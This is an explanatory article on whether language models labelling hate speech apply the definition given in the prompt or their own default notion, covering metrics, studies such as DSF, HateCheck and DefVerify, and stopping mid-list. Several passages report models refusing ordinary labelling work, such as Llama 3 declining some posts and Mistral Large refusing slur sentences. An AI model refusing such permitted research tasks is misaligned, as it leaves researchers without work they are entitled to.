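# Whether language models classify hate speech by the definition in the prompt or by their own notion of it

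## Definitions of hate speech and why accuracy does not show which one a model used

Hate speech detection is the task of deciding which posts, comments or messages count as hate speech. Online platforms need it for moderation, and social scientists need it to measure how much hatred circulates in a forum or around an election. For a long time, trained coders and paid online workers labeled the text themselves, or engineers trained classifiers on thousands of their labels. Many researchers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these can start from a written instruction alone.

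People disagree about what hate speech is, so prompts that ask a model to classify it usually include a definition, and whoever writes the prompt expects the model to apply it. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez point out that this expectation mostly goes unexamined. The term "hate speech" appears many times in a model's training data, so the model already has some notion of what it covers. The stated definition is the description of hate speech that the user writes into the prompt. The default notion is whatever the model treats as hate speech when the prompt gives no definition.

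### How a prompt becomes a classifier

A language model computes the probability of each possible next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. To use it as a classifier, the user writes a prompt that ends where a label should come and reads the model's continuation as the label.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of the uncertainty in labels obtained this way, prints a typical prompt. The prompt first asks the model to tell whether tweets contain offensive language, hate speech or both. It then defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards "a targeted group" or aims to humiliate or insult its members. Next, it lists the label names, which are the words or codes the model must output: OL or NO for offensive language or none, and HS or NH for hate speech or none. The prompt also includes a demonstration, which is an example with its label already filled in. In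 this one, someone boasts of a new apartment and swears at the reader, and the label is "OL, NH" (offensive language but no hate speech).

A prompt is called zero-shot if it contains no demonstrations. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), the research paper behind the Caltech essay, uses the term only for prompts that name the task but include neither demonstrations nor a definition.

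The definition, the label names and the post all affect the same probabilities, together with everything the model retained from training. No separate step in this procedure checks the post against the definition. A label name such as "hateful" has its own meaning, so a model could produce quite sensible labels from that word even if the definition were deleted.

### What definitions disagree about

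*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) collects 493 definitions from laws, platform policies, research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia. More than half are platform policies, mostly the same texts in many translations, so there are fewer than 493 distinct definitions. These still differ enough that the same text can count as hate speech under one definition but not under another.

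Definitions of hate speech differ in which groups they protect. A code of conduct between the European Commission and technology companies, reprinted in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025), covers race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also covers disability, caste, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and serious disease. An attack on people for being gay therefore counts as hate speech under Meta's policy but not under the European code. Another definition reprinted in the same paper extends to political opinion and social status, and gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example of hate speech.

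Definitions also differ in how severe speech must be to count as hate speech. In England and Wales, the *Public Order Act 1986* sets two thresholds. Words that are "threatening, abusive or insulting" can be an offence if the speaker intends to stir up racial hatred, or if such hatred is likely to follow. For hatred on grounds of religion or sexual orientation, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred. Words that are insulting but not threatening can therefore be an offence under the Act when they target a nationality, but not when they target a religion.

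Meta's hateful conduct policy prohibits insults that target people for a protected characteristic, including allegations of stupidity, cowardice or worthlessness. Meta covers serious threats of violence in a separate policy on violence and incitement, so a prompt that contains only the hateful conduct policy leaves out the rules for some of the worst posts. Most readers would call a death threat against a religious group hateful, and a model probably would too.

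Definitions also differ on whether implied hostility counts. One dataset of comments on Fox News articles defines hate speech to include language that "explicitly or implicitly" threatens or demeans. Meta's policy refers to "direct attacks", but it also lists stereotypes that can be expressed without rude words, such as the claim that Jewish people control the banks or the media. When Melis and colleagues broke 20 definitions down into 14 elements, they made implicit hate a separate element because many definitions omit it.

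Definitions can also contain exceptions that are hard to guess from the words "hate speech". Meta allows slurs when the poster clearly quotes them to condemn them. It treats allegations of mental illness as insults but permits them when they are based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate as the reason. A model that labels by its default notion of hate speech has little chance of reproducing that rule.

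### Four posts under two definitions

Suppose a user wants to label four short posts and is choosing between two definitions of hate speech. A post is hateful under the narrow definition if it attacks people because of their race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability or gender, and under the broad one if it insults, threatens or abuses anybody. Both are simplified from definitions that Casanova and colleagues gave to models, and the posts are invented.

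| Post | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| "The new bus timetable is confusing." | not hateful | not hateful |
| "You are hopeless at this game. Go away and let the others play." | not hateful | hateful |
| "Catholics are all liars. Never rent a flat to one." | hateful | hateful |
| "Every estate agent in this town is a parasite." | not hateful | hateful |

Both definitions give the same label to the posts about the timetable and the Catholics, but they disagree on the posts about the gamer and the estate agents. The gaming post abuses one person for playing badly, which has nothing to do with any group. Casanova and colleagues use a similar example, "you are awful at this", which may well be toxic in a game chat but is not hate speech.

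The post about estate agents is a harder case, because it attacks a whole group in terms that would be plainly dehumanising if the group were a religion. It isn't hate speech under the narrow definition because occupation is not on the list. Meta's policy similarly gives occupations some protection only when a post mentions them together with a protected characteristic.

Small changes in a definition's wording can change whether this post counts as hate speech. The definition that Melis and colleagues reprint from a widely used 2017 Twitter dataset uses the phrase "a targeted group" but does not specify which groups qualify. Estate agents are a group, so on a literal reading the post is hate speech. For the same dataset, Casanova and colleagues use a longer definition that lists attributes such as race and religion and excludes insults without an identity target, which means the post does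 not qualify. Two teams could therefore require opposite labels for the post while each believing they were using the dataset's definition.

### Where the default notion comes from

A language model acquires its default notion of hate speech in several stages of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from the web, which includes hateful posts, arguments about whether they were hateful, dictionary entries, news reports and moderation policies. In instruction tuning, developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, which can include hate speech tasks. Melis and colleagues note that Flan-T5, one of the three open models they tested, had learned from several hate speech and toxicity datasets at this stage, though not from the three datasets they tested it on. It may therefore have learned other teams' definitions from the labels in those earlier datasets. For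 the other two models, Llama 3 and Mistral, they found no clear information about the training data.

Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. This gives the model some of the raters' own sense of what is offensive, along with a habit of refusing to deal with ugly material. For example, when Korre and colleagues asked Llama 3 to label posts, it refused in 5% of cases with a bare dictionary definition in the prompt and in 1% with a much more detailed one.

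It is still unclear how much each training stage contributes. Casanova and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models and say they cannot identify the responsible stage without matched versions of a model from before and after the later training. For the same reason, they cannot tell whether a model is unable to follow a definition or whether its safety training prevents it from doing so. A model's "notion" of hate speech here means a pattern in the labels it assigns, not a sentence stored in the model. That pattern may be inconsistent and may change with the label name.

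### Accuracy, F1 and MCC

Researchers judge a model's labels by comparing them with reference labels, which human annotators gave to the same posts. Korre and colleagues had Llama 3 label 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of which annotators had marked as hateful. One of their prompts included a long definition from the Macedonian Wikipedia, translated into English. The results can be put in a confusion table, which counts how often each human label was paired with each model label.

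| | Model: hateful | Model: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hateful | 183 | 67 |
| Annotators: not hateful | 36 | 214 |

Accuracy is the share of matching labels: 183 plus 214, out of 500, or 79%. Precision is the share of the model's "hateful" labels that the annotators shared, 183 of 219, or 0.84. Recall is the share of the annotators' hateful posts that the model caught, 183 of 250, or 0.73. (Korre and colleagues counted refusals as "not hateful", so perhaps five of the 67 misses were no judgement at all.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low:

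F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.78

F1 doesn't count the 214 posts that the model correctly labeled not hateful, so it can make a bad classifier look good. A program that labeled all 500 posts hateful, regardless of their content, would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.67.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells. Write TP for the 183 posts that both sides called hateful, TN for the 214 that neither did, FP for the 36 false alarms and FN for the 67 misses. Then

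MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) = 0.59

An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference labels, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance. The program that always prints "hateful" gets 0 by convention, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Korre and colleagues report only F1, but the MCC can be calculated from their counts.

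### Why a good score does not identify the definition

None of these formulas includes the stated definition. They measure agreement with annotators, and the annotators of the Gab posts used their own coding scheme and had never seen the Macedonian definition. Yet Llama 3 reached its highest F1, 0.78, with the Macedonian definition in the prompt. The two other definitions that Korre and colleagues compared with it, one of which came from the Gab dataset itself, gave 0.70 at most. If F1 measured how closely a model follows the definition in the prompt, a borrowed definition should not score higher than the dataset's own.

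Reference labels can depart from the definition they are supposed to follow, but even if they followed it perfectly, accuracy would not show whether the model did. A model whose default notion happens to coincide with the narrow definition would label all four posts correctly when given that definition, but it would also do so without it. When the stated definition and the default notion require the same label, a correct answer does not show which one the model used.

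On a larger set of posts the trouble is one of proportion. Let *d* be the share of posts on which the definition and the default notion require different labels, and let *e* be the rate at which a model slips at random, whichever of the two it follows. A model that follows the definition has an accuracy of 1 − *e*. A model that ignores it is right on the shared posts when it does not slip, and right on the conflicting posts only when it does:

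(1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) + *de* = 1 − *e* − *d*(1 − 2*e*)

If the prompt's definition and the model's own give different labels for 5% of the posts, and the model misapplies whichever definition it uses 15% of the time, it will score 85% using the prompt's definition and 81.5% using its own. A user who sees a score of 81.5% cannot tell which definition the model used, because a model that used the prompt's definition with an error rate of 18.5% would get the same score.

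On the conflicting posts alone, the model that applies the stated definition is right on 85% and the other model on 15%. This percentage is definition adherence, the proportion of labels that match what the stated definition requires when something else favors a different label. Real models may well fall in between, with the definition changing some of their labels but not others.

Posts that the two definitions label differently can mislead too. Under the narrow definition, the posts about the gamer and the estate agents should both be labelled "not hateful", so a model that never outputs "hateful" would appear to follow the definition perfectly on them. Running the same posts under the broad definition as well exposes this. A model that applies the definition in the prompt must then change its answer on those two posts and keep it on the posts about the timetable and the Catholics. Researchers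 can therefore create the disagreement they need by choosing suitable posts, or by changing the prompt and keeping the posts the same.

Researchers can learn a model's default notion of hate speech most directly by asking it to explain the concept, or to label posts without a definition, and comparing the result with the stated definition. Before scoring, they have to select posts on which the default notion and the stated definition conflict, and check that the reference labels follow the stated definition. They can then run the model with and without the definition and measure how much the scores change. Since changes to individual labels can cancel out in an average, they can also count how many labels change under a right and a wrong definition.

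A stricter test swaps the definitions between labels. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) gives definitions for "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". If the definition of "normal" were attached to the label "hate speech", a model that followed the definitions would label harmless posts as hate speech. Other experiments put labeled examples in the prompt that contradict the definition, to see which the model follows. With a long policy, researchers can change a single rule and check whether the labels change on the posts it covers. Developers can also train a model on many policies and then test it on one it has never seen.

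## Finding out what a model counts as hate speech when given no definition

The easiest way to find a model's default notion of hate speech is to ask it to explain the term, which takes one prompt and no data. Having it label posts without a definition takes more work, because the user needs posts with suitable reference labels, but it shows how the model classifies posts, which is the behavior the user depends on.

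### The model's own explanation

*Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gave two models the prompt "Define: Hate Speech". Flan-T5-XXL, an open model, answered in one sentence that hate speech is meant to stir up hatred or violence against a group. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered in a paragraph that hate speech promotes or encourages hatred, hostility, discrimination or violence because of race, religion, disability, several other listed attributes "or other characteristics".

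These answers differ in the same ways as published definitions do. Flan-T5-XXL's sentence requires an intention to incite but accepts any group as the target, while GPT-3.5's paragraph includes encouraging discrimination and ties the attack to an attribute. The post that calls Catholics liars and tells readers never to rent them a flat is clearly hateful by GPT-3.5's definition, but someone applying Flan-T5-XXL's would first have to decide whether refusing to rent someone a flat amounts to hatred. Neither answer settles whether the post about estate agents is hateful, since "other characteristics" may or may not include a job. The user mostly needs to know about hard cases like these, which this kind of explanation doesn't cover.

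The model also writes its explanation and assigns its labels in separate runs, so the two may disagree. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this kind of mismatch for other concepts. Models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but every model tested had a high rate of wrong answers to questions about concepts it had just defined correctly, in every subject area.

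A model could still give a wrong answer by consistently applying a slightly odd rule. *PotARCin* (2026) tests for this with abstract puzzles, in which a model has to infer from a few examples how one grid turns into another. The model writes the rule as a computer program, so the researchers can run it and compare its output with the model's other answers. On one set of puzzles, when the program was correct but the model got another question about the same puzzle wrong, the wrong answer matched the program only 21.1% of the time. Most of these mistakes therefore contradicted a rule that the model had written correctly. Neither study used hate speech, but models are unlikely to be more consistent about a concept that people define in so many ways.

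### Definition-Specific Familiarity

Casanova and colleagues turn the model's explanation into a score called Definition-Specific Familiarity (DSF). They give the model the name of a concept, such as "toxic", and ask it to describe in its own words what content qualifies. They then compare the answer with a dataset's full definition, including any part about what does not count.

The comparison uses a sentence encoder, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Its developers trained it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. If **a** is the vector of the model's explanation and **b** that of the dataset's definition, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

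cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Encoders differ, so Casanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with six of them (MiniLM, MPNet, BGE-large, E5-large, Instructor-large and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small) and took the mean:

DSF = (cos₁ + cos₂ + … + cos₆) / 6

The raw correlation between DSF and accuracy was +0.74 across 54 model-dataset pairs, which covered nine models and six datasets of hate speech and toxicity. Accuracy for each pair was measured on 1,000 posts with a zero-shot prompt.

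A model might also label a dataset well because it saw the posts in training. To check this, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of a post and asked it to continue. They compared the continuation with the real ending by shared sequences of words, by the words in context, and by the passages as wholes. The raw correlations between these three measures and accuracy were −0.80, −0.76 and −0.71, but they don't by themselves show that memorizing a dataset makes a model much worse at labeling it.

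The averages for five of the datasets, taken over six of the nine models, show where these large numbers come from. The memorization score is the one based on shared word sequences.

| Dataset | Memorization | DSF | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameTox (game chat) | 0.001 | 0.784 | 90.2% |
| Twitter hate speech | 0.045 | 0.804 | 90.1% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 0.063 | 0.710 | 75.1% |
| Fox News comments | 0.061 | 0.652 | 72.3% |
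| Jigsaw (forum comments) | 0.084 | 0.458 | 70.5% |

Jigsaw is the hardest dataset and has the highest memorization score and the lowest DSF. Its low DSF may reflect the length of its definition much more than how the models define toxicity. The Jigsaw definition is a single sentence about rude comments that make people leave a discussion, while the other datasets have longer definitions that also describe what does not count. A model's explanation may be less similar to a short sentence than to a longer text. Such differences between datasets could produce a strong raw correlation even if DSF were useless for choosing between two models.

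A partial correlation removes the differences between datasets. In effect, it subtracts each dataset's average accuracy and average DSF from the models' scores on that dataset, then correlates what is left. If the nine models average 90% accuracy on game chat and 70% on forum comments, a model with 93% on the first and a model with 73% on the second both count as three points above average. The resulting correlation measures whether models whose explanations are closer to a dataset's definition also label that dataset more accurately.

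Models with higher DSF were somewhat more accurate, with a partial correlation of +0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). For the three memorization measures, the partial correlation with accuracy was between −0.15 and −0.19, so the strong negative relationship mostly disappeared. DSF accounts for about a sixth of the variation in accuracy between models on the same dataset (0.41² ≈ 0.17). That is useful for shortlisting models before anyone has labeled any posts, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

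The result holds for all six encoders, with positive partial correlations from +0.30 to +0.49. But Casanova and colleagues also tried two other versions of DSF, with more elicitation prompts and with details such as the gaming context, and chose the version that correlated best with accuracy as their main measure. Picking the best of three on the same data tends to overstate the correlation. The confidence interval is about as wide as the standard formula gives for 54 unrelated pairs, but the pairs come from only nine models, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

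Subtracting the dataset averages doesn't remove differences between the models. A capable model may write better explanations and also label more accurately on every dataset, without its default notion fitting any one definition especially well. In a smaller analysis that accounted for differences between models, the association was still positive, but the analysis covered only two models and five datasets. Casanova and colleagues call their evidence correlational. Showing a causal effect would require changing a model's DSF while holding everything else fixed.

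Even a very high DSF would not show that a model classifies posts as the definition requires. Adding the word "occupation" to the list of attributes in the narrow definition from the four-post example reverses the correct label for the post about estate agents, but an encoder will probably give the two versions nearly the same vector. DSF measures similarity of wording and general meaning, while disputes about hate speech often depend on a single exception or one item in a list.

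The association between DSF and accuracy stayed positive when the prompt contained the dataset's own definition, and it rose to +0.62 when the prompt contained four demonstrations and no definition. If a written definition replaced a model's default notion, the similarity between the two should no longer affect accuracy. The default notion may therefore still influence the labels when the prompt defines hate speech, though differences in general ability between the models would produce the same pattern. The same study tests this more directly by putting right and wrong definitions in the prompt.

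### Labels without a definition

Having a model label posts avoids the gap between how it describes hate speech and how it classifies it. The prompts are very short. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of hate speech classifiers, the prompt without a definition tells the model to classify the text for hate speech as "non-hate" or "hate". The prompt still names the concept and the labels, so the model's answers show what it associates with those words. Casanova and colleagues used each dataset's own term, such as "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". The same model may well have a different default notion for each term, so a result for "toxic" does not carry over to "hateful".

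Other details of the prompt matter too. Masud and colleagues asked models whether a statement was hateful, then asked again, naming the country where it was made. Naming the country improved Flan-T5-XXL's agreement with annotators from each of the five countries in the data. They also found that many models often failed to give a usable answer. Llama 3 failed to do so for 1,971 of about 11,000 posts, which lowered its score but doesn't show what it counts as hateful.

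To find out which published definition a model's default notion of hate speech resembles, a researcher needs the same posts labeled under several definitions. *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations in Hate Speech* (Bunovska, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses 3,634 short test sentences labeled this way. Earlier researchers had broken each sentence down into components, such as the group it targets and whether it incites violence. Bunovska and two colleagues did the same for six definitions: Bulgarian and Croatian law, the policies of Meta and Reddit, and two versions of a definition built from an academic framework. Matching each sentence's components to those of a definition gave the reference labels for that definition.

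Two small open models, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B, labeled the sentences without a definition, and Bunovska scored these labels against each set. A model's labels are the same whichever set they are scored against, so the published F1 scores and false positive rates are enough to work out how many sentences are hateful under each definition. The table also gives the F1 of a program that always outputs "hateful".

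| Definition | Share of sentences it makes hateful | F1, Flan-T5-XL | F1, Qwen2.5-3B | F1, always "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian law, Meta's policy | about 63% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Reddit's policy | about 50% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Framework definition (both versions) | about 39% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Bulgarian law | about 28% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Croatian law and Meta's policy fit best, and each model has the same score for both. The two definitions differ, but apparently not in how they apply to these sentences, so the experiment cannot show which is closer to the default. Bulgarian law fits worst. It leaves out gender, sexual orientation and disability, and both models evidently treat attacks on such grounds as hateful.

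The last column gives F1 for a program that never reads the sentences, and it shows most of the same drop from the top of the table to the bottom. F1 rises with the share of hateful sentences, so it favors broad definitions when a model flags many sentences. The MCC is a fairer measure here, and it gives the same order. Calculated from the same figures, it falls from about 0.57 for Croatian law to 0.31 for Bulgarian law with Flan-T5-XL, and from 0.48 to 0.24 with Qwen. These models' default notions of hate speech do seem closer to the broad definitions.

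Both models, however, labeled more sentences hateful than any of the six definitions would, with Flan-T5-XL flagging about three quarters and Qwen about 87%. Some of this may be due to misreading rather than a broad notion of hate speech. The test sentences include traps such as "It's obvious that men are the very opposite of stupid", which is a compliment containing a word used in insults. A model that flags this sentence has more likely missed the negation than adopted a definition that counts praise of men as hateful. Short sentences written for a test contain many more such traps than ordinary posts do, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models would flag real comments.

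In a second Delft bachelor's thesis, *Which definition of hate speech does the default behaviour of large language models…*, Xiong (2026) had two other open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, label posts without a definition. Xiong also asked them about the separate criteria of the same academic framework. Because the models might have seen the existing cases in training, Xiong repeated both tasks on newly written ones, and also checked whether rephrasing the prompt changed the results. The models labeled hateful content with high accuracy and were good at identifying the targeted group.

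The models failed on the criterion of dominance, which concerns whether the targeted group holds a dominant position in society, as men or white people do in Bunovska's data. They called almost all hostile speech "dominating". Xiong concludes that the models by default take the target into account but apply criteria too broadly, and Xiong does not single out one published definition as the closest match. The dominance result may reflect the question more than the models' notion of hate speech. A model that takes "dominance" to mean an aggressive tone will answer wrongly even if it would label attacks on powerful and powerless groups quite differently.

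The two theses are student projects that tested four fairly small models between them, and Bunovska did no significance tests. Both found that the models' defaults are over-inclusive, which makes that finding more credible, but they came from the same research group and used the same framework. Neither thesis supports a general claim that language models follow, say, Meta's policy by default.

### Differences between models

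In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same sentences and left out the definition to see what each system itself counted as hate speech. They built more than 950,000 hostile sentences from a template that combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, an insulting phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. Three of the systems were dedicated moderation tools, trained for the job. The other four were general language models, which are better evidence about default notions of hate speech.

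Mistral Large scored the hostile sentences 0.80 on average and GPT-4o scored them 0.57, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 in between. For sentences about "woke people", the scores ranged from 0.74 for Mistral Large to 0.46 for GPT-4o. All four models are from 2024, so the particular numbers are out of date.

Part of the gap comes from how the models use the scale. Fasching and Lelkes also asked for a yes-or-no label and estimated the score at which each model switched from no to yes. Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 mostly switched between 0.4 and 0.6, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tended to switch at lower scores. GPT-4o could therefore give a sentence a lower score than Mistral Large and still call it hate speech. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences that contained slurs, so its average is hard to compare with the others. Comparing labels is a better way to tell whether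 two models share a default notion of hate speech, since models that give different scores may still agree on the label.

The scores also varied with the target. Averaged over all seven systems, sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.82, race 0.79 and religion 0.74, while those about social class scored 0.58 and education 0.56. The higher-scoring targets are roughly those that laws and platform policies list as protected characteristics. Occupation is an exception, scoring 0.70, close to religion, although Meta's policy gives it little protection. The data include only three occupations, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the post about estate agents is a good test of whether a model is applying its default notion or a narrow definition.

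Fasching and Lelkes found some of the largest disagreements between systems on positive sentences. They put slurs in place of the group name in sentences of the form "All [group] are great people." For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Mistral's moderation tool scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Some systems apparently react to a slur or the mention of a hateful group, and others to how the sentence describes people. A user whose definition covers attacks on people but not offensive words alone would have to correct the first kind of system much more than the second.

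## Choosing test posts and checking that their labels follow the definition

A post on which the stated definition and the model's default notion conflict is a useful test only if its reference label follows the stated definition. Most studies take posts and labels from an existing dataset and count every mismatch as the model's mistake. But the people who labeled the dataset may have relied on their own idea of hate speech, just as a model can. Where their labels depart from the stated definition, a model that applies the definition correctly is counted as failing to follow it.

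### How often the reference labels are wrong

Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, checked the labels of reader comments from German online newspapers. They gave GPT-4o the guidelines the dataset's annotators had used, which count insults, threats and vulgar language as hate speech as well as attacks on groups. GPT-4o disagreed with the reference labels on 314 of 1,592 comments. Three annotators then relabeled 313 of them blind, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o on 201 (64%).

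Of the 201 corrections, 137 changed a comment from "not hate speech" to "hate speech". The original annotators may have labeled some rude comments "not hate speech" because most people wouldn't call them hate speech, whatever the guidelines said, but Weber and colleagues did not investigate why.

With the guidelines and no demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.5% on the old labels to 87.7% on the new ones. The annotators rechecked only comments on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the label, so every correction helped its score, and labels stayed wrong where GPT-4o had made the same mistake. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The gain is also puzzlingly small. If GPT-4o had repeated its earlier answers, the corrections would have raised its accuracy to about 93%, so its answers in the new run must have been rather different.

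The same team had earlier checked the labels without using the model's answers, by having four people who knew the guidelines relabel 91 of the comments. Each person disagreed with the reference label on 16 to 26 comments, but all four agreed that it was wrong on only five, or about 5%. They also could not judge many comments without the surrounding discussion. One person marked 18 as lacking context and another marked 45. All four gave the same label to 51 comments, and GPT-4o matched them on every one, so in this small sample the model disagreed with people only where they also disagreed with each other.

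Other estimates of faulty labels are rougher. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, reread samples from three political science datasets and rejected 4%, 10% and 8% of the reference labels, only about 11 labels in all. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, examined cases where their classifier contradicted the labels of HateXplain, a widely used dataset. After they removed 335 posts whose labels they considered problematic, the classifier's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. Removing such mismatches raises accuracy even if the labels were correct, and Eilertsen and colleagues concede that some of these cases may be legitimate disagreements.

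Researchers also make the opposite assumption, that the model is wrong when it disagrees with the human labels. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), gpt-5-mini's labels differ from the human ones in 13.6% of cases, mostly because the model labeled as hate what people had labeled as non-hate. The paper attributes these disagreements to model noise. Some of them surely are noise, but finding out how many would require relabeling the disputed texts.

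If the labels follow a different definition from the one in the prompt, some correct answers will be counted as errors. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes a French model that flags harm to people rather than offensive words. On another dataset, it disagreed with the labels on vulgar comments that attacked nobody. Those answers were correct under the model's own definition, but they lowered its score.

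### When the definition leaves the label open

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) distinguish two causes of wrong labels. In an operationalization error, a person or a model misapplies a clear rule. In a conceptualization error, the codebook (the document in which researchers define their categories) leaves out something the labeler needs to know.

In their example, one widely used codebook requires a "protest" to have at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent, while another sets no minimum and includes violence. A news report about angry youths smashing shop windows therefore has different correct labels under the two codebooks, and no correct label under a codebook that doesn't mention violence. The phrase "a targeted group" in the 2017 Twitter definition leaves a similar gap for the post about estate agents.

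Human annotators tend to notice such gaps and ask about them, which forces the researcher to decide, whereas a language model just returns a plausible label. Halterman and Keith simulated the consequences with invented data in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome, such as the opposition's vote, and violent events strongly lowered it. They estimated the effect of protests using 1,000 expert labels to correct the errors in 10,000 model labels. When the codebook excluded violent events, the estimate was right on average. When the codebook did not mention violence, the estimate was biased no matter how accurate the model was, because the expert labels shared the codebook's flaw.

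They suggest checking that two experts, working separately with only the codebook, agree almost perfectly. This assumes that a complete codebook gives every text one correct label, and they leave truly subjective tasks aside. People will keep disagreeing about whether a post is hateful, but whether it meets a written definition is a narrower question that they can settle for many posts.

### HateCheck

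Researchers can avoid many doubtful labels by writing the posts themselves, as Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did in *HateCheck*. It contains 3,728 English posts, averaging about nine words, in 29 functional tests. Each test covers one thing a classifier should get right, such as recognizing a direct threat or not flagging a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. Eighteen tests contain hateful posts, and the other eleven contain harmless posts that closely resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". A classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will label both posts the same way and get one wrong.

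HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. This is close to the narrow definition in the four-post example, so HateCheck already includes posts on which the narrow and broad definitions disagree. One test has 65 posts that abuse individuals ("You make me sick"), and another has 62 that attack unprotected groups ("Artists are parasites to our society"). HateCheck labels all of them non-hateful. In December 2020, Google's moderation tool Perspective correctly labeled 85% of the abuse against individuals and 63% of the attacks on unprotected groups as non-hateful. It labeled 98.6% of the posts that dehumanize a protected group as hateful.

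The researchers wrote 3,901 posts and had five annotators label each one. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on all but 22 posts. The researchers dropped those 22 and the other posts built from the same templates, 173 in total. Agreement was high partly because they had left out subjects on which people differ, such as humor. They warn that a good score rules out particular weaknesses but doesn't show that a classifier works well in general. The posts have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides similar tests in ten languages.

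### DefVerify

HateCheck's labels follow its own definition of hate speech, so some are wrong for a user with a different definition. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) get around this in *DEFVERIFY* by recording the features of each post that are needed to work out its label under a given definition. They note which group the post targets, whether that group is dominant in society, and whether the post refers to it by name, stereotype or slur. They also note whether the post insults the group or incites hatred, violence or discrimination.

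They then went through a dataset's definition and marked each feature as included, excluded or not mentioned. If the definition excludes dominant groups, for example, every attack on men is labeled non-hateful. They removed HateCheck's misspelled posts, which left 2,968 posts, and added attacks on men and white people. They also assembled 285 posts that are offensive but don't target a group, 120 of them new.

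Khurana and colleagues used these posts to compare the definitions behind six datasets with what classifiers trained on those datasets detect. They trained fBERT and RoBERTa five times each on every dataset. Because the test posts are so simple, the researchers expected the classifiers to be around 80% accurate or better on whatever a definition clearly covers.

| Dataset | What the definition covers | What the classifiers did |
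|---|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy (tweets) | racism and sexism against minorities | did badly on race, gender and nationality; correctly ignored groups outside the definition |
| Davidson (tweets) | hatred, violence and insults against a group; no list of groups | good on violence, average on hatred and insults |
| Founta (tweets) | hatred and insults based on listed attributes | average on both, with many false alarms |
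| Measuring Hate Speech Corpus | attacks on dominant and other groups | good on violence; missed many attacks on every kind of group |
| HateXplain | attacks on listed groups, including men and white people | missed most hateful posts |
| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | attacks on marginalized groups, not on men or white people | good on most features, but labeled attacks on white people hateful |

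The same classifiers reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of roughly 0.68 to 0.83 on test posts from their own datasets. A user who looked only at those scores would have missed the gaps.

Khurana and colleagues searched the training posts for causes. In the Talat and Hovy dataset, the word "black" appears in only 64 posts, 11 of them labeled racist, and the sentence "A woman must be obedient" is labeled racist rather than sexist. In the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, one post that calls men trash is labeled hate speech, but two similar posts are not. In the Dynamically Generated dataset, 746 of the 1,140 posts containing "white" are labeled hateful, even though the dataset's definition excludes attacks on white people. Many of these posts claim that white people are superior, so the labels may well be right, and the classifier may have learned to associate the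 word with hate.

A classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that the labels are wrong, since the dataset may contain too few examples of that kind of post. Three of the datasets also have a separate label for offensive or abusive posts, and HateCheck has no such label. When Khurana and colleagues removed those posts from the training data, accuracy improved on most features. They did not test prompted models or give their classifiers a definition. For someone testing a prompted model, the inconsistent labels matter most, because studies put a dataset's definition in the prompt and score the answers against that dataset's labels.

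### Building a test set

To build a better test set, a researcher can start by rewriting the definition as yes/no questions. The narrow definition in the four-post example needs two:

1. Does the post attack a person or a group?
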